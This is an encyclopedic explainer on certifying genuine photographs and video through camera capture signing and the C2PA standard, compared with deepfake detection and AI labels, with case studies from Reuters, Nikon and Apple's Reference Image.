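# Certifying genuine photographs and video instead of labelling AI fakes

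## What certifying real media means and how a signed photograph works

Certifying genuine media is one response to convincing AI-made photographs and video. In capture signing, a camera or phone attaches a cryptographic signature at the moment of recording, and anyone who later receives the file can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. The more familiar response is to find the fakes, or to get AI companies to mark what their systems produce. Human rights groups began building capture-signing tools in the early 2010s. Camera makers, news agencies and technology companies followed, and many of them now use an open standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body.

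In March and April 2023, the photographer Violeta Santos Moura used a prototype Canon camera to record the damage from Russian attacks along the front lines in eastern Ukraine for the news agency Reuters. The camera computed an identifier from each picture and its time, date and location, then signed the result, according to Thomson Reuters' *Reuters new proof of concept employs authentication system* (2023). Suppose a stranger sees one of those pictures on social media, next to a comment calling it AI-generated. She can try to tell whether it is fake by looking for odd shadows or running the file through a detector, or she can look for the camera's signature to see whether the picture can be shown to be real.

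A viewer who finds no sign of fakery in a picture may still be looking at a good fake, and the word "fake" is itself imprecise. On 1 December 2026, the fact-checking site Lead Stories examined a photograph of the US congressman Ro Khanna watching football on television with his father, which carried an AI watermark. According to *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026), the watermark was there because someone had digitally altered parts of a real photograph to protect the family's privacy. Viewers needed to know the picture's history, because calling it fake would have been wrong and simply saying it wasn't would have hidden the alteration.

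### Detection, watermarks, AI labels and capture signing

The methods on offer differ in which files they cover and in whose help they need.

| Method | How it works | Files it covers | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software or an examiner infers from the content whether someone generated or altered the file | Any file, with no mark on it | Nobody |
| Watermarking | A tool embeds a signal in the pixels or sound, usually an imperceptible one | Mainly AI output | Whoever runs the generator, and whoever holds the decoder |
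| AI labels | A visible notice or metadata entry discloses the use of AI | AI output, and real recordings that someone edited with AI | The creator, the editing tool or the platform |
| Capture signing | The camera signs the recording as it makes it | Real recordings from equipped devices | The camera maker, the photographer, and everyone who edits or distributes the file |

Watermarks and AI labels depend on the cooperation of people who make synthetic media, and a determined forger will pick a tool that adds neither. Detection doesn't require their cooperation, but its results are inferences and are sometimes wrong. Capture signing relies instead on people who want to be believed. A Reuters photographer has good reason to sign her pictures, and a forger gains nothing by leaving the signature off. However, every program that handles a picture between the camera and the reader has to preserve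 the signed record, and any one of them can lose it.

### Integrity, provenance and truth

Integrity, provenance and truth are easy to confuse. Integrity means the file is unchanged since someone signed it. Provenance is the file's origin and editing history. Truth here means the scene is what the caption claims.

A signed photograph can have the first two and lack the third. If a photographer pays an actor to lie in the rubble, a signing camera will record the scene faithfully and sign it. If someone posts a genuine picture from 2023 as news from another city, the signature is still valid, although an alert viewer could catch the lie from the signed date and place. In an explainer on its standard, C2PA (2025) disclaims any judgement about whether provenance data is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, adds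 that belief in the content has to depend on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

C2PA's technical specification defines "authenticity" as a set of facts about a file that anyone can verify cryptographically as free from tampering. Most people who hear that a news photograph is authentic will take the word to mean much more.

### One photograph from shutter to screen

According to Simon's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire*, the camera in the Ukraine prototype appended a custom signature to the end of each image file, and C2PA records were added only later, in the newsroom. Several cameras now on sale write C2PA records themselves, and the process described below is for one of those.

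When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera turns the sensor data into an image file and runs it through a hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, while any change to the file produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same number.

The camera then writes a manifest, the signed block of statements that C2PA calls, in its non-technical vocabulary, a Content Credential. It has three parts:

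- The assertions are individual statements. Two are compulsory: a list of actions, which for a new photograph contains "created", and the hash of the image, which C2PA calls a hard binding. A camera will usually add its model and settings and a thumbnail, and sometimes a GPS position.
- The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each.
- The claim signature is a digital signature over the claim, which the camera makes with a secret key.

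Let *m* be the image and *H* the hash function. One assertion, *A₁*, contains *H(m)*. The claim *C* contains *H(A₁)*, *H(A₂)* and so on, and the signature is *s* = Sign(*secret key*, *C*). The signature therefore depends on the claim, the claim on every assertion, and *A₁* on the image. If someone changes a pixel or a GPS coordinate, either a hash will not match or the signature will not verify. The manifest normally sits inside the image file, so the image hash skips the bytes that hold it; otherwise the manifest would have to contain a hash of itself.

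The signature comes with a certificate, a small file in which an issuer vouches that a public key belongs to a particular signer. C2PA uses the same certificate format that web browsers use to identify secure sites.

A manifest can also carry a timestamp. The signing device or a later program contacts a time-stamping authority over the internet, which signs a statement that the manifest existed at that moment. The authority does not verify when the photograph was taken. The capture time in the manifest comes from the camera's own clock, and Canon (2026) says in the small print for its news organisation system that it does not guarantee this time. The timestamp's main use is to let a validator confirm, even years later, that the certificate was valid when the manifest was signed. Without a timestamp, the manifest stops validating when the certificate expires. A photographer with no connection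 can add the timestamp afterwards, as long as the certificate is still in date.

Next, an editor crops and brightens the picture, as photo desks do with almost everything they publish. These edits change the hash. If the editing software supports C2PA, it checks the camera's manifest and records the result. It then writes a second manifest that identifies the original as its "parent", lists the edits and contains the new version's hash, and signs it with the software's own certificate. The file keeps both manifests, but only the newest, called the active manifest, matches the current pixels.

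Reuters' *Preserving trust in photojournalism through authentication technology* shows how easily this step goes wrong. The agency's picture-management system, FotoWare, automatically made small changes to the metadata of every upload, and each change broke the chain before an editor had touched the picture. FotoWare had to develop a procedure for sending files back through the signing system. Reuters also found that signing slowed the prototype camera, which made it harder to get good pictures in a war zone, and that the extra steps significantly slowed delivery.

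After a photograph is edited, a validator can still verify the camera's signature on the first manifest, but it cannot recompute the first hash because the original pixels are no longer in the file. The viewer must instead rely on the editing software's signed record of the changes. AFP (2025), the French news agency, tested a way around this during the 2024 US elections. A prototype Nikon camera signed each picture in C2PA format, and the agency kept the original on a secure server and embedded an invisible watermark in the edited copy that linked back to it. Anyone with a particular browser plugin could then compare the two.

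To check a signed photograph, a validator verifies the signature with the public key, recomputes the image's hash and compares it with the stored one. It also assesses how far the certificate can be trusted. C2PA's specification grades manifests by increasingly strict tests. A "well-formed" manifest follows the rules of the format. A "valid" one must also have a matching signature made while the certificate was in date, and there must be no notice that the issuer has revoked the certificate. For a "trusted" manifest, the certificate must also trace back to an issuer on the validator's trust list.

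A signature must be trusted as well as valid, because anybody can generate a pair of keys at home, make a certificate in the name of Reuters and use it to sign a picture with a mathematically valid signature. Only the trust list distinguishes that signature from the agency's. C2PA maintains an official list, which certificate issuers can join if they meet its requirements, and validators may let users add other issuers. Genuine pictures can also fail these tests. *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers*, a page from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, includes an image from the Canadian broadcaster CBC whose older certificate does not validate.

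### When the record is broken, missing or about AI

If someone changes one pixel of the signed photograph and leaves the manifest in place, the hashes no longer match, and the validator reports that the content has changed since signing. The viewer does not learn which pixel changed, who changed it or whether the change matters. The validator reports the same failure whether a program shrank the picture to save space or a forger swapped a face.

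If the manifest is missing, the validator has nothing to check, and the viewer learns nothing about whether the picture is genuine. This is common and doesn't imply malice. C2PA acknowledges that social media platforms often remove or corrupt manifests when they resize images. As a backup, a publisher can store a copy of the manifest in an online repository and link the picture to it with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is similar to a hash, but software computes it from the general look of an image so that it survives resizing. Fingerprint matches are approximate, and C2PA recommends that a person check them before relying on them.

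A photograph that never had a manifest gives the same blank result as one that lost it. An image that never had one might come from an old phone or from an AI generator that doesn't sign its output. In *Content Credentials* (2025), the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts advise against trusting a file less merely because it lacks provenance, but they expect that the public may do so anyway once signing is common.

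Finally, a picture that no camera took can also have an intact, trusted manifest, because the same standard is used to label AI output. An image generator can write and sign a manifest that records the picture as machine-made and even includes the user's prompt as an "input". According to Young and colleagues, the Microsoft project that fed into C2PA was meant to certify authentic news, and disclosing AI content was a later use. Because C2PA now both certifies real media and labels synthetic media, a viewer who sees that an image has Content Credentials has to open them to find out which kind it is.

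### From activist apps to phones

Capture signing predates the AI systems that now make it urgent. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, traces it to about 2011, when he and colleagues at the human rights organisation WITNESS began building capture tools with the software developers of the Guardian Project. The tools were meant to counter people who dismissed real footage from Syria and elsewhere as false. Their app InformaCam dates from 2013, and the work continues today as ProofMode. Around the time of InformaCam, the two groups were also pitching an "Eyewitness Mode" for every camera. They spoke to Apple in 2016 or 2017 but, in Gregory's judgement, were too early.

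Truepic, an American firm, built "controlled capture" apps, which operate the camera themselves and seal the image before the user can alter it. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which campaigns for the use of provenance records, began in November 2019 as a joint venture of Adobe, Twitter and The New York Times, according to Dublin Core, a metadata standards organisation. A year later the photographer Sara Lewkowicz tried a test device from Truepic and the chipmaker Qualcomm, and the newspaper's researchers then used the same device, according to the initiative's *New York Times R&D Team Launches a Pragmatic Use Case*. Meanwhile, Microsoft and the BBC were leading a similar effort, Project Origin. C2PA combined the work of the initiative and Project Origin in February 2021, with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic as founders, and released its first full specification in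 January 2022.

Leica's M11-P followed in 2023. It was the first camera with Content Credentials built in, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Leica Launches World's First Camera with Content Credentials*. For a while, signing was limited to specialist equipment, with Nikon, Sony and Canon adding it to professional models. Canon began rolling out its newsroom system in May 2026 after testing it with Reuters; the system supported two cameras and required paid activation. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* offers its own verification service for still images. Phones have made signing available to many more people. Google's Pixel 10 brought C2PA signing to an ordinary handset in 2025, and in September 2026 Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro with Reference Image, an opt-in mode that signs pictures using Apple's own method.

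## The case for certifying real media, premise by premise

The argument for having cameras sign their pictures rests on five premises:

1. Detection is unreliable, and it gets worse as AI generators improve.
2. Watermarks and AI labels bind only those makers of synthetic media who choose to cooperate.
3. Camera and phone makers are few, and they have reasons of their own to cooperate.
4. A signature is much harder to forge than an appearance.
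5. People need proof of what is real, because others are dismissing genuine footage as fake.

Some advocates conclude that certifying real media should replace efforts to identify fakes. Others want certification in addition to those efforts, a position that much weaker premises can support.

### 1. Detection and its error rates

Detectors do well on the test sets that researchers build for them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on media that people had come across in 2024 and flagged as possibly AI-made. The 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images came from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service open to journalists and later to the public. The material covered 88 websites and 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items real or fake by tracing them to their sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and dropped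 any they could not settle.

The usual score for a detector is its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Nine open-source detectors that had scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on their original test data scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new material. Commercial products did better. The best correctly classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio, though the audio figure is inflated because the team had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. None reached 90%, the team's lower estimate for trained human analysts.

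People tend to bring a checking service the files they can't judge for themselves, so this was a harder test than an average day's uploads. The detectors also failed partly because they were out of date. Two of the video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, the technique behind generators such as OpenAI's Sora. After they were retrained on some of the new material, the gap shrank to 5.4%. For this reason, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes a detector that its developers keep updating. But someone still has to collect and label fakes from each new generator before a detector can learn from them.

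Newer results are no better. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, assembled 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-made or AI-edited, and put them all through simulated reposting on platforms such as WhatsApp, TikTok and X. None of the 18 detectors they tested caught more than 15% of the fakes when set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos. Five rounds of recompression lowered one leading detector's AUC from 0.93 to nearly 0.5. All 18 detectors have public code, so the result doesn't cover commercial products. More than half the videos also went through at least five rounds, which is harsher than a single upload. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found that detectors changed rank from one generator to the next, so a good score against one generator is a poor guide to performance against another.

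These benchmarks use different material, so they can't show a decline from year to year, but practitioners do report one. After the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) described a growing gap between the sophistication of AI deception and analysts' ability to detect it.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a reason the decline may not reach zero. He told Pan, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking Deep Fakes*, that AI companies build generators to fool the human eye and have little incentive to fool his algorithms, so a picture can look perfect and still have measurable flaws. In June 2026 he was still confident of solving almost any case, according to a New York Times profile excerpted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026). But each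 investigation takes time, and he put the half-life of a social media post at under 90 seconds. The premise is therefore sound for automatic screening of uploads, but much weaker when an expert can spend a day on one file.

Automatic screening has a further problem, which would remain even with a good detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images, and a platform runs it on 10,000 images. The results depend heavily on how many of those images are fake:

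| | 1% of images are fake | 50% of images are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 90 of 100 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Real images flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 250 of 5,000 |
| Total flags | 585 | 4,750 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 15% | about 95% |
| Fakes among the images that pass | 10 of 9,415 (0.1%) | 500 of 5,250 (9.5%) |

If *p* is the share of fakes, *t* the share of fakes caught and *f* the share of real images wrongly flagged, the proportion of flags that are right is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When fakes are rare enough, *f*(1 − *p*) is much larger than *tp*, so most flags are wrong. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid says that keeping false positives low is the hardest part of the job, and that people ignore a system with too many of them, as they ignore car alarms.

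The bottom row of the table matters more to a photographer who wants people to believe her. As fakes become more common, a flag becomes more reliable but a clean result becomes less reliable. When half the images are fake, nearly one in ten of those that pass is fake, even though the detector itself has not changed.

### 2. Watermarks, AI labels and those who opt out

In *On-Device Watermarking* (2025), software engineer Houssam Kherraz argues that even a watermark nobody could remove would be useless unless the vast majority of AI providers and users adopted it. Anyone can run a model at home without a watermark, and a small country could attract AI companies by not requiring one. He also worries about spoofing, in which an attacker adds an AI watermark to a real image so that software classifies it as AI-generated. A politician could use this to discredit a genuine but embarrassing photograph.

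All of this applies to determined deceivers, but many people who generate images don't want to deceive anyone, and labels can work for them. An image made with ChatGPT comes with a signed credential, and LinkedIn reads it and displays a small symbol, according to GetReal Security's *Today’s Fight Against Malicious Digital Media* (2025). In the interview with Pan and colleagues, Farid wanted to stop the average creator of harmful material first and then keep making it harder for the rest, though he accepted that a state with Russia's resources would still get through.

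Farid points out in *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI* that capture signing also needs cooperation, including from browsers, which have to display the result. But a photographer who opts out loses only a way to prove that her picture is genuine, while a forger can opt out of watermarking and pass off a fake as real.

### 3. Camera makers and their motives

Kherraz wants to move the effort from AI companies to hardware makers. He calls his proposal watermarking, but it is a form of capture signing. In a digital camera, the sensor turns light into electrical charge and a converter turns the charge into bits. He would put an "Authenticity Signature Chip" directly after the converter to sign the bits before other software could alter them. Each chip would have its own key. Manufacturers would need a licence to use the design, so that certificate issuers could identify every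 manufacturer, and C2PA records would track later edits. Microphones could work the same way. Vilesov, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Solutions to Deepfakes*, had already asked whether camera hardware and cryptography could verify real images once fakes became indistinguishable from them.

Kherraz expects manufacturers to agree for two reasons. There are fewer of them than AI developers, and they are based in fewer jurisdictions, so governments can regulate them more easily. They also stand to lose customers if people generate pictures instead of taking them, and provable authenticity would give people a reason to buy a camera.

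His precedent is Blu-ray, whose licensing bodies give decryption keys only to manufacturers that follow their rules, and can revoke a key after a leak. This comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is. Manufacturers had to join the Blu-ray scheme to make players that could play protected discs, but they don't need to join a signing scheme to make cameras that take good photographs.

So far, the commercial motive seems real but slow to produce results. Apple announced its signing mode nine or ten years after WITNESS suggested one. In 2024, Farid called signing at the moment of recording "highly reliable", but thought it would probably take a decade to become widely available because hardware cycles are so slow.

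Signing hardware also creates a privacy problem that could put off the photographers who need it most. If each camera has a unique key, anyone can collect the pictures it signed and look for clues to the owner's identity, which could endanger a journalist. Sharing one key among many cameras protects the journalist's identity, but if that key leaks, every picture from those cameras is discredited. Kherraz prefers to give each chip a set of keys and have it pick one at random. According to Gregory, Apple gives each sensor its own key, but Apple's servers check the sensor's signature and then put the same Apple signature on every finished image.

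Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also suggests that camera makers do the certifying. In December 2025 he predicted that platforms would get worse at identifying AI content as it improved. "It will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media," he wrote, in a post quoted in Engadget's *Instagram chief*. By fingerprinting he meant cryptographic signing at capture, not matching images by their general look. Engadget objected that he was passing the problem to others, even though Meta, which owns Instagram, had spent tens of billions of dollars on AI that year and admitted that it could not reliably detect AI content on its own platform. Mosseri also gave few details of how signing would work at the necessary scale.

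The objection is fair, because camera makers can't make certification work alone. A signature does nothing for viewers on Instagram unless Instagram preserves it and shows them the result. Mosseri did assign some of the work to Instagram, though. His plans for it include labelling AI-generated content, verifying authentic content and showing signals of how credible an account is, according to The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct to trust*.

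### 4. Forging a signature and forging a picture

The main reason to expect capture signing to remain effective longer than detection is that better image generators don't help anyone forge a camera maker's signature. Generators keep getting better and cheaper, which makes convincing fakes easier to produce, but a forger without the maker's secret key would still have to break the signature scheme.

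However, forgers can deceive people without breaking the cryptography. Paquin, a member of C2PA's technical working group, accepts that an attacker can't impersonate another signer cryptographically but warns that a forged credential could still mislead people, as a lookalike web address does. An attacker might also steal a key, or use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen. The premise compares a signature with an appearance, so it overlooks the weaknesses that devices, keys and inattentive viewers add to a signing system.

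A valid signature also persuades only people who trust the signer. Kherraz makes this complaint about C2PA, arguing that people who distrust a government may suspect its signed pictures are AI-generated, that an authoritarian state can sign its propaganda, and that a stranger without a certificate gets no benefit. He considers the standard on its own only a minor improvement over checking whether the host website is trustworthy. He wants the signature to come from the hardware so that viewers need not trust the person or institution holding the camera, although they would still have to trust the camera's manufacturer.

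### 5. Genuine footage and the liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The name dates from 2018, but the tactic is older. Denials of Syrian footage led WITNESS to build its capture tools, and those denials came years before anyone could have generated such footage with AI. In Gaza, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), talk of AI has given new language to long-standing efforts to dismiss Palestinian documentation as staged. Sam Gregory, the head of WITNESS, warned in 2021 that authoritarian governments could use the mere existence of deepfakes to deny phone footage of state violence, including in Myanmar.

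EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that early in the Iran war of 2026, people were sharing fakes as real and wrongly flagging real images as fake. In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, WITNESS researchers anlen and Alimardani (2026) followed two of the genuine images.

The photojournalist Erfan Kouchari took the first after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. A user on X posted coloured "heatmaps" of his photographs, along with answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, and called the pictures very likely AI-generated. Two specialists who examined the heatmaps found they did not look like real forensic output, and one believed AI had produced them. A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. Kouchari posted his originals beside the edited versions and said that even raw files and hundreds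 of other proofs would not convince his accusers. He later deleted the post.

The second picture, which The New York Times published on 9 March, showed crowds in Tehran after the announcement of a new Supreme Leader. An account calling itself a research institute claimed it was fabricated, based on an error level analysis, which looks for uneven compression in an image. The account had run the analysis on a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's interface still in the frame. Its thread drew more than 600,000 views, and the newspaper's correction reached far fewer people.

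anlen and Alimardani suggest that photo agencies should require content credentials. A credential might well have helped the newspaper, since anyone in honest doubt could have checked the picture's history instead of arguing about compression. It would probably have done less for Kouchari. He was working for a state-affiliated outlet that many Iranians distrusted, and independent confirmation from another photographer had not protected him.

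Cases like these show that denial happens, but not how often it succeeds. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Some then saw a made-up response in which the politician falsely claimed the story was misinformation. One version appealed to general uncertainty about what is true, and the other urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents. In two experiments, some participants watched the scandal on video and others read a transcript.

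Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations when used against text, and in the first experiment the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Denial mostly failed against video. The exception was the appeal to supporters, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in the November 2022 experiment but had no significant effect in February 2021.

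This counts against the premise, because the liar's dividend was largest for written reports, which cameras can't certify. The denials also raised support without consistently lowering belief in the scandal. If supporters mainly want a reason to stay loyal, proof that the video is genuine may not change their minds.

However, the experiments predate today's video generators, and they concerned American politicians rather than strangers in a war zone. Viewers now doubt a good deal of real video. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, 225 students and AI specialists judged 22 clips and called about a third of the real ones AI-generated. The specialists did no better than the undergraduates. Reviewers in the crisis-video benchmark made the same mistake in 22.8% of their judgements of real footage. Participants in both tests were looking for AI because the researchers had asked them to, which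 may have made them more suspicious than usual, and none heard a denial from someone they supported. Repeating the experiments of Schiff and colleagues today would be a much better test of whether denial has begun to work against video.

### Replacing detection and labels, or adding to them

Kherraz comes closest to arguing that certifying real media should replace labelling fakes. He thinks the field has taken the wrong approach to pictures and sound, and that AI watermarking researchers should concentrate on text, which no sensor records. But his plan will help only once signing hardware is widespread. Until then, people will have to judge most genuine recordings by other means.

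Farid's own casework shows that detection is still useful for footage that was not signed when it was recorded. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, consulted him and another forensics expert, Siwei Lyu, about viral clips from the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. They judged that one clip, of a uniformed man running across a room before an explosion, was probably real, although others appeared to be AI-generated. No camera signature could have been added to that clip afterwards. Farid often works from shadows, lighting and geometry, according to Longreads' summary of a profile in *Science*, and these can be examined in footage from any camera.

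He has a stake in both approaches. He has advised the Content Authenticity Initiative since June 2023, and he co-founded GetReal, which sells detection. In an article for GetReal Security, he recalls attending the initiative's launch meeting in January 2020 and expecting it to go nowhere, and says he is delighted to have been wrong. He calls provenance standards "absolutely part of the solution" but says they do not eliminate the threat from deepfakes and forensic techniques remain critical. His company also looks for impostors on live video calls, which signing photographs does not prevent.

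Others close to the technology take a similar view. Paquin describes AI detectors as a last line of defence for files without provenance. According to Gregory, Apple's signing system itself uses a kind of detection, in which a private AI model checks whether the raw data looks like something an Apple sensor could physically have produced. TechSpot's *Instagram CEO says in the age of AI, you can't assume* quotes Mosseri's proposal to "label AI-generated content and verify authentic content".

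The premises give good reason to add capture signing to detection and labels, especially for news agencies and others who know in advance that someone may challenge their pictures. They would justify replacing detection and labels with signing only if nearly every genuine recording carried a signature that was still intact when it reached the viewer, so that a missing signature was evidence of a fake.

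## What a camera's signature proves and how it can fail

A valid signature on a photograph proves that a device holding a particular secret key signed exactly these data. If the certificate is good, the viewer also knows who vouches for the key. The mathematics would work equally well on a shopping list, and as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes, a cryptographically valid record can still mislead. Before a viewer can conclude that somebody photographed this scene at the stated time, five more things must be true:

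- The pixels came from the camera's sensor, and nobody substituted others before the camera signed them.
- Nobody else can use the key.
- The recorded time is right.
- The validator checks everything it should, including whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.
- The lens was pointing at a real scene, and not at a screen, a print or a performance.

C2PA borrowed its certificate system from the web, where the attacker is usually a stranger on the network. But a camera may belong to the forger, who can take it apart, alter its software and try again as often as he likes. Microsoft's researchers concluded that a conventional offline camera cannot give what they call high-confidence results. Young and colleagues want manufacturers to build cameras with secure enclaves, which are isolated hardware that protects the keys and the signing process even if someone takes over the rest of the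 device.

### Signing after processing and signing at the sensor

Software has to turn a camera sensor's raw output into a viewable picture. Most sensors measure only one colour at each point, so the software estimates the other two, a step called demosaicing. It then corrects for the lens, adjusts the tones and compresses the result. A manufacturer can sign the finished file, which gives the photographer a signed picture that anyone can open. But a picture falsified before signing would still get a valid signature, so every program that runs before that step must be trustworthy. In its technical account of Reference Image, Apple (2026) describes two weak points in such designs: an attacker could feed false pixel data into the connection from the sensor, or take over the operating system and change the picture before it is signed.

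A camera can sign an image that its sensor did not record, as Nikon's Z6 III did. Nikon added C2PA signing to the camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Owners requested a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reported that within about a week a photographer known as Horshack had found a flaw in one of the shooting functions. He used it to make the camera sign an AI-generated image, without needing to steal the key. A signature made inside the sensor would have covered only what the sensor recorded.

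Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Fixing the firmware could not be enough, because images already signed through the flaw would still validate, as noted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Nikon therefore withdrew every certificate it had issued for the function, which also left photographers without the proof for their genuine pictures. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, the company told owners that they could no longer use the credentials as proof of provenance.

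### Apple Reference Image, step by step

Apple chose to sign at the sensor and do the processing later, on its own servers. The process runs as follows, according to Apple, Gregory and Rechsteiner (2026), in *«Apple Reference Image»*:

1. The photographer turns the feature on in the phone's settings and selects Reference mode in the camera app. The phone restarts the camera sensor in a restricted state, in which the sensor's firmware cannot alter the pixel data.
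2. When she takes a picture, the sensor immediately signs the raw data with a key that it generated in the factory and never releases. The operating system receives the data already signed.
3. The phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs the few values that come from outside the sensor, such as focal length and digital zoom. A factory record links the two components, so Apple can later confirm that they belong to the same phone.
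4. The phone obtains cryptographic timestamps from before and after the capture.
5. It stores the result as a "digital negative" next to the ordinary photograph, which the owner can edit as usual. The negative can stay there indefinitely.
6. If the photographer chooses to develop the negative, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that its own staff cannot see the data. The servers check the signatures and the pairing of sensor and chip, score the raw data for signs of fraud, and do the minimum processing needed to produce a viewable JPEG.
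7. Apple's signing service signs the JPEG, with the same Apple signature for every customer. The signature combines RSA-3072, a long-established scheme, with ML-DSA-87, a newer one meant to withstand quantum computers.

After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner rescues it.

The timestamps replace the camera's own clock, which an owner can set to any date. The phone collects a signed token from Apple's time service every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest. The sensor signs this token together with the pixels. Since the token didn't exist before the time recorded on it, *T₁*, the sensor must have signed after that. Once the phone has a connection again, it requests a second timestamp, *T₂*, which shows that the signed data already existed by then. The moment of capture, *t*, therefore satisfies *T₁* ≤ *t* ≤ *T₂*.

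If a phone collects a token at 14:00, loses its connection, takes a picture at 14:10 and reconnects at 20:00, the reference image proves only that the picture was taken between 14:00 and 20:00. According to Rechsteiner, if the servers cannot verify the earlier timestamp, Apple substitutes 31 March 2026, because the feature did not exist before that date.

Apple also planned for failure because "no security system is perfect", according to a passage quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). It can revoke a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor. Nikon had to withdraw all its certificates, whereas Apple could revoke the photographs from one tampered phone without affecting other owners' pictures.

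### What Apple's design leaves open

Gregory calls the approach "the most reliable yet seen" for ensuring that a photograph shows reality. He had campaigned for such a feature and worked on the guiding principles for C2PA, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He praises the company for basing the proof on the sensor, for not tying trust in a picture to the photographer's identity, and for preparing a response to compromise. He also approves of leaving out location data, which can be wrong and can endanger the photographer.

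The main check either passes or fails, but Gregory points out that Apple's fraud score is probabilistic. Apple also keeps a running score for each camera and can revoke a whole series of pictures if it drifts too far from what the sensor should physically produce. Apple keeps how the model works private so that forgers can't design around it. Gregory finds this secrecy defensible, although it would also make a mistaken revocation hard to contest.

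For now, few photographs can benefit. The feature is off by default and works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which start at $1,199 and $1,299. At launch, Apple (2026) excluded China because of regulatory requirements and did not offer capture in the European Union, although users there could develop and view reference images. Viewers need an Apple device with the 2026 operating systems, so a newspaper reader with an Android phone cannot check the picture directly.

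C2PA records the steps between the original and the published version, while Apple preserves an unedited original for comparison. Apple criticises the C2PA approach because a failure anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed. That criticism is fair for edited files, but a manufacturer using C2PA can still sign images at the sensor. A reader of Schneier's *Apple's Verified Photography System* (2026) argued that Apple could have built its system on the open standard and made it work with other companies' products.

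Using Apple's system also means relying on Apple for the sensor, the time service, the development and the final signature. Outsiders can inspect the code that develops the pictures, and Apple records each version in a tamper-evident public log. They have to trust the company's revocation service more directly, because it keeps a private record of which sensor took which photograph. Another of Schneier's readers worried that someone could declare a journalist's phone compromised to discredit all the evidence on it. Nothing suggests that Apple has done this, but the power to revoke every picture from a sensor is useful to anyone who can pressure the company.

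The private record also limits Apple's privacy promise. Apple requires that no outside observer be able to link two reference images to one device, but its own revocation service can link them. Schneier wrote, contrary to Apple's account, that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. Undeveloped negatives can also reveal private information. According to Apple's support page, as quoted by one of Schneier's readers, they may contain the phone's serial number and the full frame, including parts the photographer had excluded by zooming in.

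### Failures in checking

A secure camera is of little use if the viewer's software checks its signature badly. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), including a researcher from the US National Security Agency, examined C2PA's specification, its validators and the programme that certifies products. They also used formal methods, in which analysts model a protocol mathematically and search for any sequence of steps that defeats its goals. They concluded that people should not yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

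They also found that anyone who receives a file can replace the optional timestamp that protects its C2PA signature, because the timestamp refers to the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Validators will then display the new date without warning that it may not be the original. A changed date could cast doubt on a genuine photograph of a disputed event. The team proposes putting a timestamp inside the signed statements, much as Apple includes its earlier time bound in the data that the sensor signs.

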